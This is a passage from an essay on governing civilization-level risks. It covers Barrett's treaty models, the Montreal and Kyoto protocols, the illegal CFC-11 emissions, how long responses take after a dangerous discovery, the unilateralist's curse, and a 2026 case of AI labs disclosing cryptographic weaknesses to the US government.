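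In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare several ways of governing AI between states. They prefer an internationally monitored halt, and think an American national project to gain unilateral control over AI would carry a high risk of war. A third option is for states to slow one another down by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Like nuclear retaliation, this would penalize states without a world authority. It would work only while governments could see and reach their rivals' projects, and Barnett and Scher warn that both could become harder if advanced AI no longer required many thousands of specialized chips.

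## Harms from many small actors: the Montreal and Kyoto protocols

In a Type-2b vulnerability, such as Bostrom's "worse global warming", there is no particular actor to watch, whereas two rival superpowers can at least watch each other. Bostrom imagines a climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide, costlier clean energy, no workable way of cooling the planet artificially, and a long first phase in which the gas builds up with little visible effect before temperatures rise sharply.

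Bostrom concedes that civilization could probably never have arisen on a planet with such a sensitive climate, since the air held about ten times as much carbon dioxide in the Cambrian period as it does now. He therefore suggests a less far-fetched version, involving a gas that hardly exists in nature. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer and are also powerful greenhouse gases. If industry had needed far more of them, and their effect on the climate had been dramatic but delayed, they might have been a black ball. Governments got rid of CFCs through the Montreal Protocol of 1987. They tried to limit greenhouse gases through the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but emissions kept rising.

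### How small a temptation is enough

Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income would be enough to tempt half the world. This is less cynical than it sounds, because someone who earns $20,000 a year would give up $200 by refusing a 1 per cent saving, and one person's refusal among 8 billion would almost certainly not change the outcome.

The ozone story includes a rare case of large-scale voluntary restraint. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and spray cans are not central to anyone's life. This fits Bostrom's guess, since the private gain from using a spray was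 close to zero, but the case doesn't show where the threshold lies.

A government can discourage a harmful action without making people more altruistic. If the action saves people 1 per cent of their income, a tax on it of 2 per cent of income removes the temptation, and many states already collect far larger taxes. But nearly 200 governments would each have to tax their own citizens, while most of the benefit went to people abroad. Governments would then face the same temptation that Bostrom describes for individuals.

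### Why large coalitions unravel

The economist Scott Barrett has studied this problem since the early 1990s. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty, so its members must want to stay in it. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives a version of the argument simple enough to work through by hand.

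Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and each decides whether to cut its emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 units and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone therefore loses 2.5. If all 100 act, each gains 100 − 3.5 = 96.5.

Suppose *k* countries sign a treaty, and the signatories choose whatever is best for them as a group. If they cut, each signatory gets *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*.

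| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | What happens if one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | The other three stop cutting, and the leaver gets 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | The other four carry on, and the leaver gets 4 |
| 100 | 96.5 | (none) | The other 99 carry on, and the leaver gets 99 |

Three members would each lose 0.5 by cutting, so they would not cut. A coalition of four therefore holds together, because if any member left, the other three would stop cutting. In a coalition of five, a member can leave and still benefit from the cuts of the other four. Only a coalition of four is stable, and it gives the world a total gain of 386 units, 4 per cent of the 9,650 available.

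In a treaty of 100 countries, the members could not credibly threaten to all stop cutting if one left. A country that believed the threat would stay, but carrying it out would reduce each remaining member's net benefit from 95.5 to 0. The other 99 would instead meet, reconsider and carry on without the country that left. Barrett requires that an agreement survive such a meeting. Without this requirement, repeated dealings between patient countries could sustain cooperation among any number of them. With the costs and benefits used here, the requirement limits full cooperation to a world of four countries or fewer, however often they deal with each other.

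In general, if a cut costs *c* and benefits each country by *d*, the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. Here *c*/*d* is 3.5, so the coalition has four countries. If the benefit of each cut doubled to 2, the potential gains from cooperating would roughly double, but the stable coalition would shrink to two. If a cut instead cost 99.5, all 100 countries would take part, but each would end up only 0.5 better off. Barrett concludes that self-enforcing treaties achieve the least when countries have the most to gain from cooperating.

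He also assumes that every country keeps its promises, and the stable coalition still has four countries. A norm of keeping treaties binds only the states that sign them, and no norm obliges a state to sign. Diplomats who concentrate on catching cheats may therefore be working on a smaller problem than getting countries to sign.

Real countries differ, can make partial cuts, and care about their reputations, so nobody should expect a treaty to have exactly four signatories. Barrett acknowledges this, and he examines whether full cooperation can last rather than how far countries might get without it.

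### What a trade penalty changes

Suppose the treaty's members restrict trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses 0.05 units for every member. Joining still means a net loss of 2.5 from making the cut. With 30 members, an outsider loses 1.5 from the restrictions and is better off staying out. With 60 members, it loses 3 and would be better off joining. The two losses are equal at 50 members, and each new member beyond that further increases the loss from staying out. Once all 100 countries have joined, a country that left would save 2.5 but lose 4.95.

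The world now has two stable outcomes, a coalition of four and a coalition of everyone, and needs a way to get from the first to the second. A treaty can provide one by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it, so that no country risks sharing the burden with only a few others. The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications before it could take effect, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals.

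The penalty must also be one that members would actually impose, because a trade ban hurts exporters on both sides. It must be large enough for the problem, too. If a cut cost 7 units instead of 3.5, a country that left a treaty with 100 members would save 6 units and lose only 4.95 to the penalty. Countries would then leave even if all of them had joined, and each would give up a gain of 93 units.

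### The two protocols compared

The table compares the two treaties. Its cost and benefit figures are estimates that Sunstein compiled from the period when the American government was making its decisions.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, in force | 1987, 1989 | 1997, 2005 |
| Parties, including the EU | 198, which is every country | 192, without the United States |
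| First obligations | Halve CFCs by 1998; freeze halons, a related group of chemicals, from 1992 | Industrialized countries to average about 5 per cent below 1990 emissions in 2008–2012 |
| Developing countries | A ten-year delay, then cuts | No limits |
| Trade with non-parties | Banned in the chemicals and some products containing them | Unrestricted |
| Payments to poorer countries | A fund that began with $400 million | Pledges of $410 million a year, made in 2001 |
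| Cost to the United States | $21 billion (1985 dollars) | $325 billion (1990 dollars) |
| Benefit to the United States | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Result | Nearly 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals phased out | Members met their targets, while world emissions rose |

The Montreal Protocol's estimated benefits to the United States were about 170 times its $21 billion cost. The Environmental Protection Agency expected the treaty to prevent 245 million cancers among Americans by 2165, more than five million of them fatal. Had the United States acted alone, the same measures would still have brought it an estimated $1,373 billion in benefits at the same cost. These figures depend on valuing future lives almost as highly as present ones, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimates were considerably off.

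In Barrett's terms, a rich country gained more from its own CFC cuts than they cost, so it had no reason to wait for other countries to act. Ozone was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. The US government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol.

Industry's position changed along with the costs. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel in the 1970s that the ozone theory was pure speculation. By 1986 American companies had made real progress with substitutes, and DuPont endorsed international limits. Sunstein thinks it probably worried about its public image and saw a chance to sell the new chemicals to the world. DuPont's one condition was that the agreement be as broad as possible, so that manufacturers could not move production to countries outside it.

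CFCs were a valuable export for Imperial Chemical Industries, and the British government resisted controls until late in the negotiations. European governments wanted only a freeze and the Americans wanted a 95 per cent cut, so they compromised on 50 per cent. Three years later, in London, the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, with more time for developing countries. By then, Imperial Chemical Industries had also seen a market for substitutes.

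On climate, Europe pressed for limits and the United States resisted them, the reverse of their positions on ozone. Sunstein takes this as evidence that neither is greener by nature and that each was following its own interests. For the United States, Kyoto's estimated costs were about 27 times its benefits, whereas Montreal's benefits far exceeded its costs. One prominent analysis found that Kyoto would reduce warming by only 0.03 degrees Celsius by 2100, because it required only modest cuts and exempted the countries whose emissions were growing fastest.

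Those estimates were disputed even then. Clinton administration officials forecast both low and high costs for the same treaty, and later studies put the damage from climate change much higher. A treaty that does little by itself might also be worth joining if it leads to a stronger one, as the original Montreal Protocol did. But the outcome in 1997 depended on senators, who believed that Kyoto was a bad bargain.

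The American figures also suggest how much temptation a state can resist. At 5 per cent interest, a total cost of $325 billion is equivalent to a permanent payment of about $16 billion a year, or less than 0.3 per cent of American national income in 1990. The comparison is rough, and the Senate objected to the exemptions as well as the expense. Still, a saving well below Bostrom's 1 per cent was enough to keep the richest country in the world out of an agreement it thought would do little good.

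### The illegal CFC-11

By 2010 the Montreal Protocol had banned worldwide production of CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* calls this the treaty's first known substantive violation.

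Global measurements showed that somebody was emitting CFC-11, but not where. Two monitoring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, happened to lie downwind of the source. The researchers explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that they used weather data to simulate how pollution travels and worked out which places could have produced the readings. Most of the increase they found came from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) estimated the increase at 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000.

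Meanwhile, journalists and environmental campaigners found Chinese foam makers using the banned chemical. According to the German science news service idw, the Chinese authorities reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities. The authorities' factory inspections had found only very small amounts compared with what the atmospheric data implied, so without those data, inspectors could easily have concluded that little was wrong.

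Emissions then fell quickly. The world released about 52,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, according to Science News, down from an average of 69,000 a year between 2014 and 2018. About 60 per cent of the decline came from eastern China (Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*). Some of the damage is still to come, because foam leaks its gas slowly. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimate that the region's stock of unreleased CFC-11 had grown by up to 112,000 tonnes, more than twice the world's emissions in 2019. They nevertheless think the recovery of the ozone layer has not been substantially delayed.

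China acted without any public threat of trade sanctions. The factories responsible were defying the Chinese government, which had little to lose by closing them and could avoid some embarrassment by doing so. The case is encouraging about cheating by small firms, but it doesn't show what would happen if a major power decided that a banned chemical was essential to its economy.

The tracing also depended on where the stations were. Chinese production explained only about half of the increase, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise of a Climate Super-Pollutant*. Large parts of the world had no station close enough to reveal a local source, and the treaty's members have since begun to extend the network. CFC-11 was also much easier to police than a harmful activity that leaves no such trace would be, because it has no natural source and anyone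 with the right instrument can measure it in the open air.

### Kyoto's members and its results

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol set no such limits. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Australia did not ratify it until the end of 2007.

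Several of the countries that accepted targets under the Kyoto Protocol had promised very little. Russia agreed to stay at its 1990 level when its emissions had already fallen by 30 per cent with the collapse of the Soviet economy, and it could sell the difference to other countries. Germany had absorbed East Germany and its failing factories, and by 1997 its emissions had fallen by more than the 8 per cent that the protocol listed for it.

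Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol although its target required real cuts, a decision that cost alone would not have predicted. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2003 they were 24 per cent above it, compared with 13 per cent for the United States. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compares four parties that had joined with the two countries that had then refused to ratify, and looks at electoral incentives, policymakers' convictions and political institutions as well as cost. Such factors may get a country into a treaty, but they did not keep Canada in. In December 2011 its government announced that it would leave, saying that it would otherwise have to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' emission permits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the end of the period in which Canada was supposed to meet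 its target, and Canada faced no penalty.

Later rules under the Kyoto Protocol required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. But a country could avoid this penalty by leaving the protocol, as Canada did, or by declining a target for the next period.

Sunstein, using data through 2003, expected most European Union members to miss their targets. All 36 countries that took full part in the first period complied, though nine emitted more than their allowance and made up the difference with permits from elsewhere. As a group, the members beat their targets by about 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but roughly 2.2 billion of that was "hot air", the surplus that former communist countries held because their economies had shrunk. The 2008 recession also helped.

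Kyoto thus had excellent compliance but very little effect, which is close to what Barrett's model would predict, because states either made promises that were easy to keep or stayed out. Even fewer states took on targets in the second period, from 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took none, and the amendment that created the period came into force only on its last day, 31 December 2020.

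### Paris and after

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with national pledges. Each government writes its own pledge, revises it every five years, and faces no penalty for missing it. Almost every country joined. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021) reports Barrett's criticism of the agreement and his view that climate negotiators should learn from the Montreal Protocol, whose ban on trade with non-members left them a smaller market each time another country signed.

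The United States has since shown how easily a country can leave. It withdrew from the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That same month President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 framework convention, under which both Kyoto and Paris were adopted. Most other countries have stayed in, which is more than one would expect from a strict reading of Barrett's model, although they are obliged to do only what they choose.

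Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, roughly two-thirds more than in 1990. The outlook has nevertheless improved since the Paris conference, when the forecast was 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming this century. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees, and that pledges, if kept, would lower this to between 2.3 and 2.5.

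It is hard to say how much of this improvement the agreement caused. Electricity from new solar plants became about 90 per cent cheaper after 2010, and a government that builds them to save money would do so without a treaty. But subsidies that governments adopted partly to limit climate change helped lower the price.

Since January 2026 the European Union has also applied a charge to certain imported goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertilizer, based on the emissions released in making them. The charge is lower for goods from countries with their own carbon price, which gives other governments a reason to tax carbon themselves and keep the revenue. It is much weaker than Montreal's trade ban because it covers only a few industries and has little effect on countries that sell few of these goods to Europe.

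### Good design or an easier problem

Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits Montreal's success to credible sanctions and well-designed means of enforcing compliance. Sunstein emphasizes American costs and benefits. Magraw (2008), president of the Center for International Environmental Law, replied that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and how much broader and deeper the measures to deal with it must be. A small number of companies made CFCs, a single family of chemicals, whereas carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, steelworks, ships and home heating in every country.

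Ozone depletion was plainly the easier problem. Rich countries would have gained by acting alone, and many cut CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required. But the Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts show that acting alone would not have been enough. By 2050 the ozone layer would have lost 15.7 per cent of its ozone without any controls and 10.4 per cent if only the United States had applied the treaty's limits. By 2100 the losses would have been 50 and 49 per cent, because growth in production elsewhere would have offset almost all of the American cuts. With the treaty in force, the agency expected a loss of 1.2 per cent.

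Other countries' contributions account for the difference between 49 per cent and 1.2 per cent, and many of those countries had weaker reasons to take part. The fund paid developing countries to switch, the delay gave them time, and the trade ban made staying out unattractive. The ease of the problem explains why rich countries wanted a treaty, but the treaty's design explains much better why everyone else joined and why factories did not simply move.

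A later amendment to the Montreal Protocol provides a partial test, because it applied the same design to greenhouse gases. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to warm the climate strongly. In 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down, again with later deadlines for poorer countries, money from the fund and an eventual ban on trade with non-parties. More than 160 countries have ratified the amendment. The US Senate, which had opposed anything like Kyoto by 95 votes to 0, approved it in 2022 by 69 to 27. American manufacturers supported it because they were already selling the next generation of substitutes.

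Kigali suggests that the design can work for climate when the activity is narrow and a replacement exists, but it does not show that the same design would have rescued Kyoto. Montreal's members could credibly threaten to ban trade in refrigerators and spray cans. Almost every traded product involves some carbon dioxide, so a comparable ban for climate would have been close to an economic blockade, and few governments would have believed the threat. How well sanctions could work therefore depended partly on how easy the problem was. Sunstein also warns against drawing general conclusions from only two treaties.

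### When the stakes are civilization

Some governments would do better if the danger were as grave as in "worse global warming", because a large country benefits more from its own cuts when the harm is greater. China now emits about a third of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, and if the alternative were 15 degrees of warming, a Chinese government would have strong reasons to cut emissions whatever other countries did. The same could be true of the United States, India and the European Union. Small countries would still be tempted to leave the cuts to the large emitters.

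How much governments know about the danger may matter as much as its size. Suppose again that there are 100 countries, that a cut costs each country 3.5 units, and that a catastrophe will cost every country 200 units unless enough of them cut. If everybody knows that it takes 60 cuts to prevent the catastrophe, a treaty among 60 countries is self-enforcing, because any member that left would save 3.5 units but lose 200.

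If nobody knows the number, and it is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, each cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 2 units to each country. That is less than the 3.5 units a country gives up by cutting, so no country will act alone, and Barrett's rule gives a stable coalition of two. With only two countries cutting, the probability of catastrophe is 98 per cent, although the catastrophe is exactly as bad as before and all 100 countries could have prevented it by giving up 3.5 units each.

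This is why the delay in Bostrom's scenario is so dangerous. While the gas accumulates without visible effect, governments can tell themselves that the limit is far away, and each can hope that its own emissions will not be the ones that matter. Scientists could improve the odds considerably by finding out where the limit is. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 did something similar for CFCs by replacing a disputed forecast with measured ozone loss.

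If the limit stays uncertain, the remaining options change what countries gain and lose. Members can penalize outsiders, pay reluctant countries to join, or wait for a cheap substitute to make the harmful activity pointless. All three worked for CFCs. A Type-2b black ball would be an activity more profitable than CFCs were, as widespread in the economy as fossil fuel use, and without a foreseeable substitute. Trade penalties would have to be very large, and they would also hurt the countries imposing them. For such a case, Bostrom proposes an institution able to compel every state to do its part. States would have to create it by agreement, and those that expected to gain by staying out would have the same reasons to refuse.

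## Whether cooperation can form in time after a dangerous discovery

Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs in 1974 and the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer was thinning slowly enough for governments to take that long and still prevent most of the damage. Bostrom worries that governments would have much less time to respond to a black ball. Even if every state would eventually sign an agreement, it would come too late if someone used the technology first.

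### The parts of a reaction

Let *t* be the time from a discovery until somebody else can use or repeat it. Within that time people have to notice the danger (*n*), agree on a response (*a*) and build it (*b*), so their margin is

margin = *t* − (*n* + *a* + *b*)

Suppose governments need three months to notice the danger, two years to agree on a response and one year to build it, while others can repeat the discovery after 18 months. The response would be ready 21 months too late. Halving the negotiating time would still leave it nine months late. The steps can overlap, though, and anything people built before the discovery doesn't add to the total.

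Bostrom expects agreement to be slow. Diplomats have to explain why the world needs an arrangement, answer objections, settle the details and set up institutions. Holdouts and domestic opposition can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant government agrees, another may have changed its mind.

Bostrom adds that protection may have to be in place before the danger is clear to everyone. In the formula, *t* − *n* would then be negative, and even quick diplomacy could not help. This can happen if the danger is easy to deny, as the ozone theory was when a DuPont executive called it speculation, or if nobody can explain the danger without spreading the secret, as Szilard finds in the easy-nukes story.

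In Bostrom's worst case, a leading laboratory publishes an ordinary paper, and a week later a blogger trying to attract readers explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or days to respond.

### Why one dissenter is enough

If 100 research groups independently make the same discovery and each has a 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A secret also tends to last longer when fewer groups know it. If each group has a 1 per cent chance of publishing in any given month, the chance of a leak reaches 50 per cent after about three weeks with 100 groups, seven months with ten, and almost two years with three.

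A group can cause harm even when none of its members is malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models people who all want what is best for everyone but estimate an action's value with random errors. Each can act alone, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person will wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with 100 it is practically certain.

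"The Unilateralist's Curse" uses the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become reluctant enough to cancel the bias toward acting. They might pool their evidence, hold a vote, or demand a bigger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a person who knows that three others face the same choice should act only if the estimated value exceeds 1, rather than 0.

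Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history may not support their principle of conformity. Many advances came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among officials on whether to leak the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on this concession. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects instead that the curse is not a general flaw in collective action, since people who allow for their own fallibility can largely escape it.

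Neither objection is very reassuring about a black ball. Society could survive the mavericks who turned out to be wrong, but it would not survive a mistake about a black ball, and it takes only one person who fails to allow for error to release the secret.

Having many independent actors can slow an agreement as well as speed up a leak. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one party can spoil a plan, for example by refusing to ratify a treaty that requires unanimity. If 100 governments must all agree and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is again 63 per cent.

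### Five earlier cases

| Case | First warning | Collective response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Early 1939 | American journals withhold papers from 1940 | Germany never learned that carbon was suitable for a reactor |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Pause in mid-1974, Asilomar conference in February 1975, US guidelines in 1976 | The pause held, and the feared harm did not appear |
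| Ozone depletion | 1974 | Montreal Protocol in 1987 | Countries phased out nearly all the chemicals |
| Avian influenza | Late 2011 | Research pause from January 2012 to January 2013 | The pause held, but both disputed papers appeared in full |
| Mirror life | December 2024 | Voluntary restraint, with conferences in 2025 | No mirror cell so far |

Physicists saw the danger of fission within weeks of its discovery, but their first attempt at secrecy failed, and the second worked only once the war had begun. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. But when the war began, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

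The recombinant DNA pause went more smoothly. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop the work until they could meet to discuss its safety. They kept to this until the conference at Asilomar in California, about seven months later, where scientists broadly agreed on how to proceed. The case is good evidence that scientists can stop quickly, but few laboratories had mastered the technique, most of them relied on public money, and everyone expected to resume soon. The danger also turned out to be slight, so the pause is poor evidence that stopping would contain a black ball.

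The pause in H5N1 influenza research came too late to affect the work that prompted it. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States reported altering the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Thirty-nine researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to a year. The pause stopped new experiments of this kind, but the two original papers were published during it, in May and June 2012. The US government did not suspend funding for such experiments until October 2014.

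Mirror life is the most hopeful case because the warning came early. The proteins and DNA of every known organism have a particular handedness. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of these molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognize it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers broadly agreed that nobody should create mirror bacteria but disagreed about how much preliminary work to give up, since mirror molecules could make useful drugs.

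A decade would be enough time for any of the other responses in the table except the ozone treaty, but the estimate dates from 2024, and AI could shorten that time by speeding up biology. Restraint has also required little sacrifice so far, because few laboratories could attempt a mirror cell and its benefits are distant and uncertain.

The quick responses all came from small professional communities, and the only response that bound governments took 13 years. None of the five cases involved a discovery that was immediately dangerous, valuable to rivals and easy to repeat.

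### Cryptography in December 2026

A discovery closer to that description became public on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had made the discoveries while testing unreleased AI models, had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the exact dates, and said that the public faced no immediate threat. Even a general failure of encryption might fall short of Bostrom's definition of devastation, but it would pose the same problem of timing, because attackers could exploit the weaknesses before defenders replaced the vulnerable systems.

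The government had known of the danger for months. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google held private talks that summer with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. They told the agency that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 9 September, Pimpale (2026) publicly warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break the mathematics behind private messaging and web browsing.

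The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Reuters cites two unnamed sources who said that Google had paused as well, one of whom said that Anthropic had been holding off since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

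The government made the discoveries public on 2 December, sooner than even the companies had expected. The NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a notice with two other federal bodies it reported no immediate and widespread threat (both quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets, after which the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

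Some of this confusion was probably unavoidable. Naming the weak algorithm would have helped a bank decide which system to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. The officials settled for a warning that recommended a fix without explaining why it was needed.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against pausing or slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Testing a code also strengthens it, since people have reason to trust a code only after experts have repeatedly failed to break it. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), Goldwasser thinks the findings show a need for adaptable defences,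 but not that current encryption is failing. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

The discoveries support Goldwasser to some extent. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could probably do the same once it had comparable models. But VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. In that case, more research would give a rival results it could not yet have produced itself. Whether a pause makes sense depends largely on whether theft or independent discovery is likely to come first. Theft seems the greater worry until the American lead is short enough that a rival could soon make the same discoveries itself.

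A pause uses up some of a developer's lead over its rivals. One source in a Geo News report said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A second source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

Cooperation formed here within months, but between a few American companies and a government with great power over them. The Chinese developers whose progress partly determines the deadline were not involved.

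The defenders' main advantage was that cryptographers had designed "post-quantum" encryption years earlier, because they expected quantum computers to break current methods. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the US standards agency published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, with government deadlines for adopting them that run to 2035. Large quantum computers have still not arrived, but the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses that the AI models found, so defenders could install them without having to invent a defence first. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

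That defence may not be perfect either. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) reports that shortly before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the newer mathematical puzzles designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that those papers are unrelated to the weaknesses they reported. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a method of breaking the code becomes available, so any upgrade may come too late to protect messages already sent.

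### How much time a lead gives

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the time between a capability appearing in the most advanced AI models and reaching widely available ones. During that time, people know what dangerous users will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner thinks preparing is a better aim than trying to keep a capability out of dangerous hands forever.

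Training the best AI model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop only a couple of years later. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

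The 90-day estimate gives a rough idea of the buffer, since the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. A company that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model can extend the buffer by keeping the model private. If it waits six months to release the model, and downloadable models catch up three months later, the buffer is nine months. This is only an illustration, because the lag in a particular skill could be much longer or shorter than the general lag of 90 days.

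Nine months is a short time for a government to act. The American policy on DNA synthesis will take full effect 29 months after the presidential order that called for it, even though it applies only to recipients of federal funding. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves up to seven months from their announcement to replace their cryptography, and few organizations have comparable staff or such strong reasons to hurry.

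Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of dangerous capabilities, and researchers can get better at forecasting them so that preparation starts earlier. Secrecy may help delay release, but it interferes with forecasting. The NSA had months to prepare for a weakness in encryption, while most banks and hospitals learned of it in December.

Toner doubts that this will be enough if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive within a few years. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions on what AI systems can do, not a replacement for them.

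Even a short delay can be worthwhile. If a technology brought a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe every month until a defence was ready, releasing it one month later would avoid roughly two percentage points of risk, provided that work on the defence continued. Bostrom uses this point against scientists who say that somebody else will make a dangerous discovery if they don't. He replies that their work would be a waste of money if it didn't make the discovery happen sooner.

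### Building the response in advance

No plausible lead would give governments time to build the surveillance system Bostrom describes for a Type-1 vulnerability. A system that could catch almost anyone preparing mass destruction would take many years to build and make reliable, and gaining political support would also take time. Bostrom therefore suggests that states could develop the capacity beforehand and leave most of it unused until a black ball appears.

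This removes *b* from the formula. It would also remove most of *a* if governments agreed in advance who may switch the system on and for what reasons. But *n* remains, because somebody has to recognize the danger and convince whoever controls the switch. A standby system would do nothing about a danger that officials denied. If they set the threshold low enough to avoid this, false alarms would keep the system running. Ten worrying discoveries a year, each followed by a month of full surveillance, could keep it on for ten months.

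A universal surveillance system kept on standby may also fail when people first depend on it. Police forces improve by making mistakes and correcting them, which an unused system has had no chance to do. A realistic test would require watching real people, so the more often a government tested the system, the less it would resemble one on standby. The system would be open to abuse even while idle.

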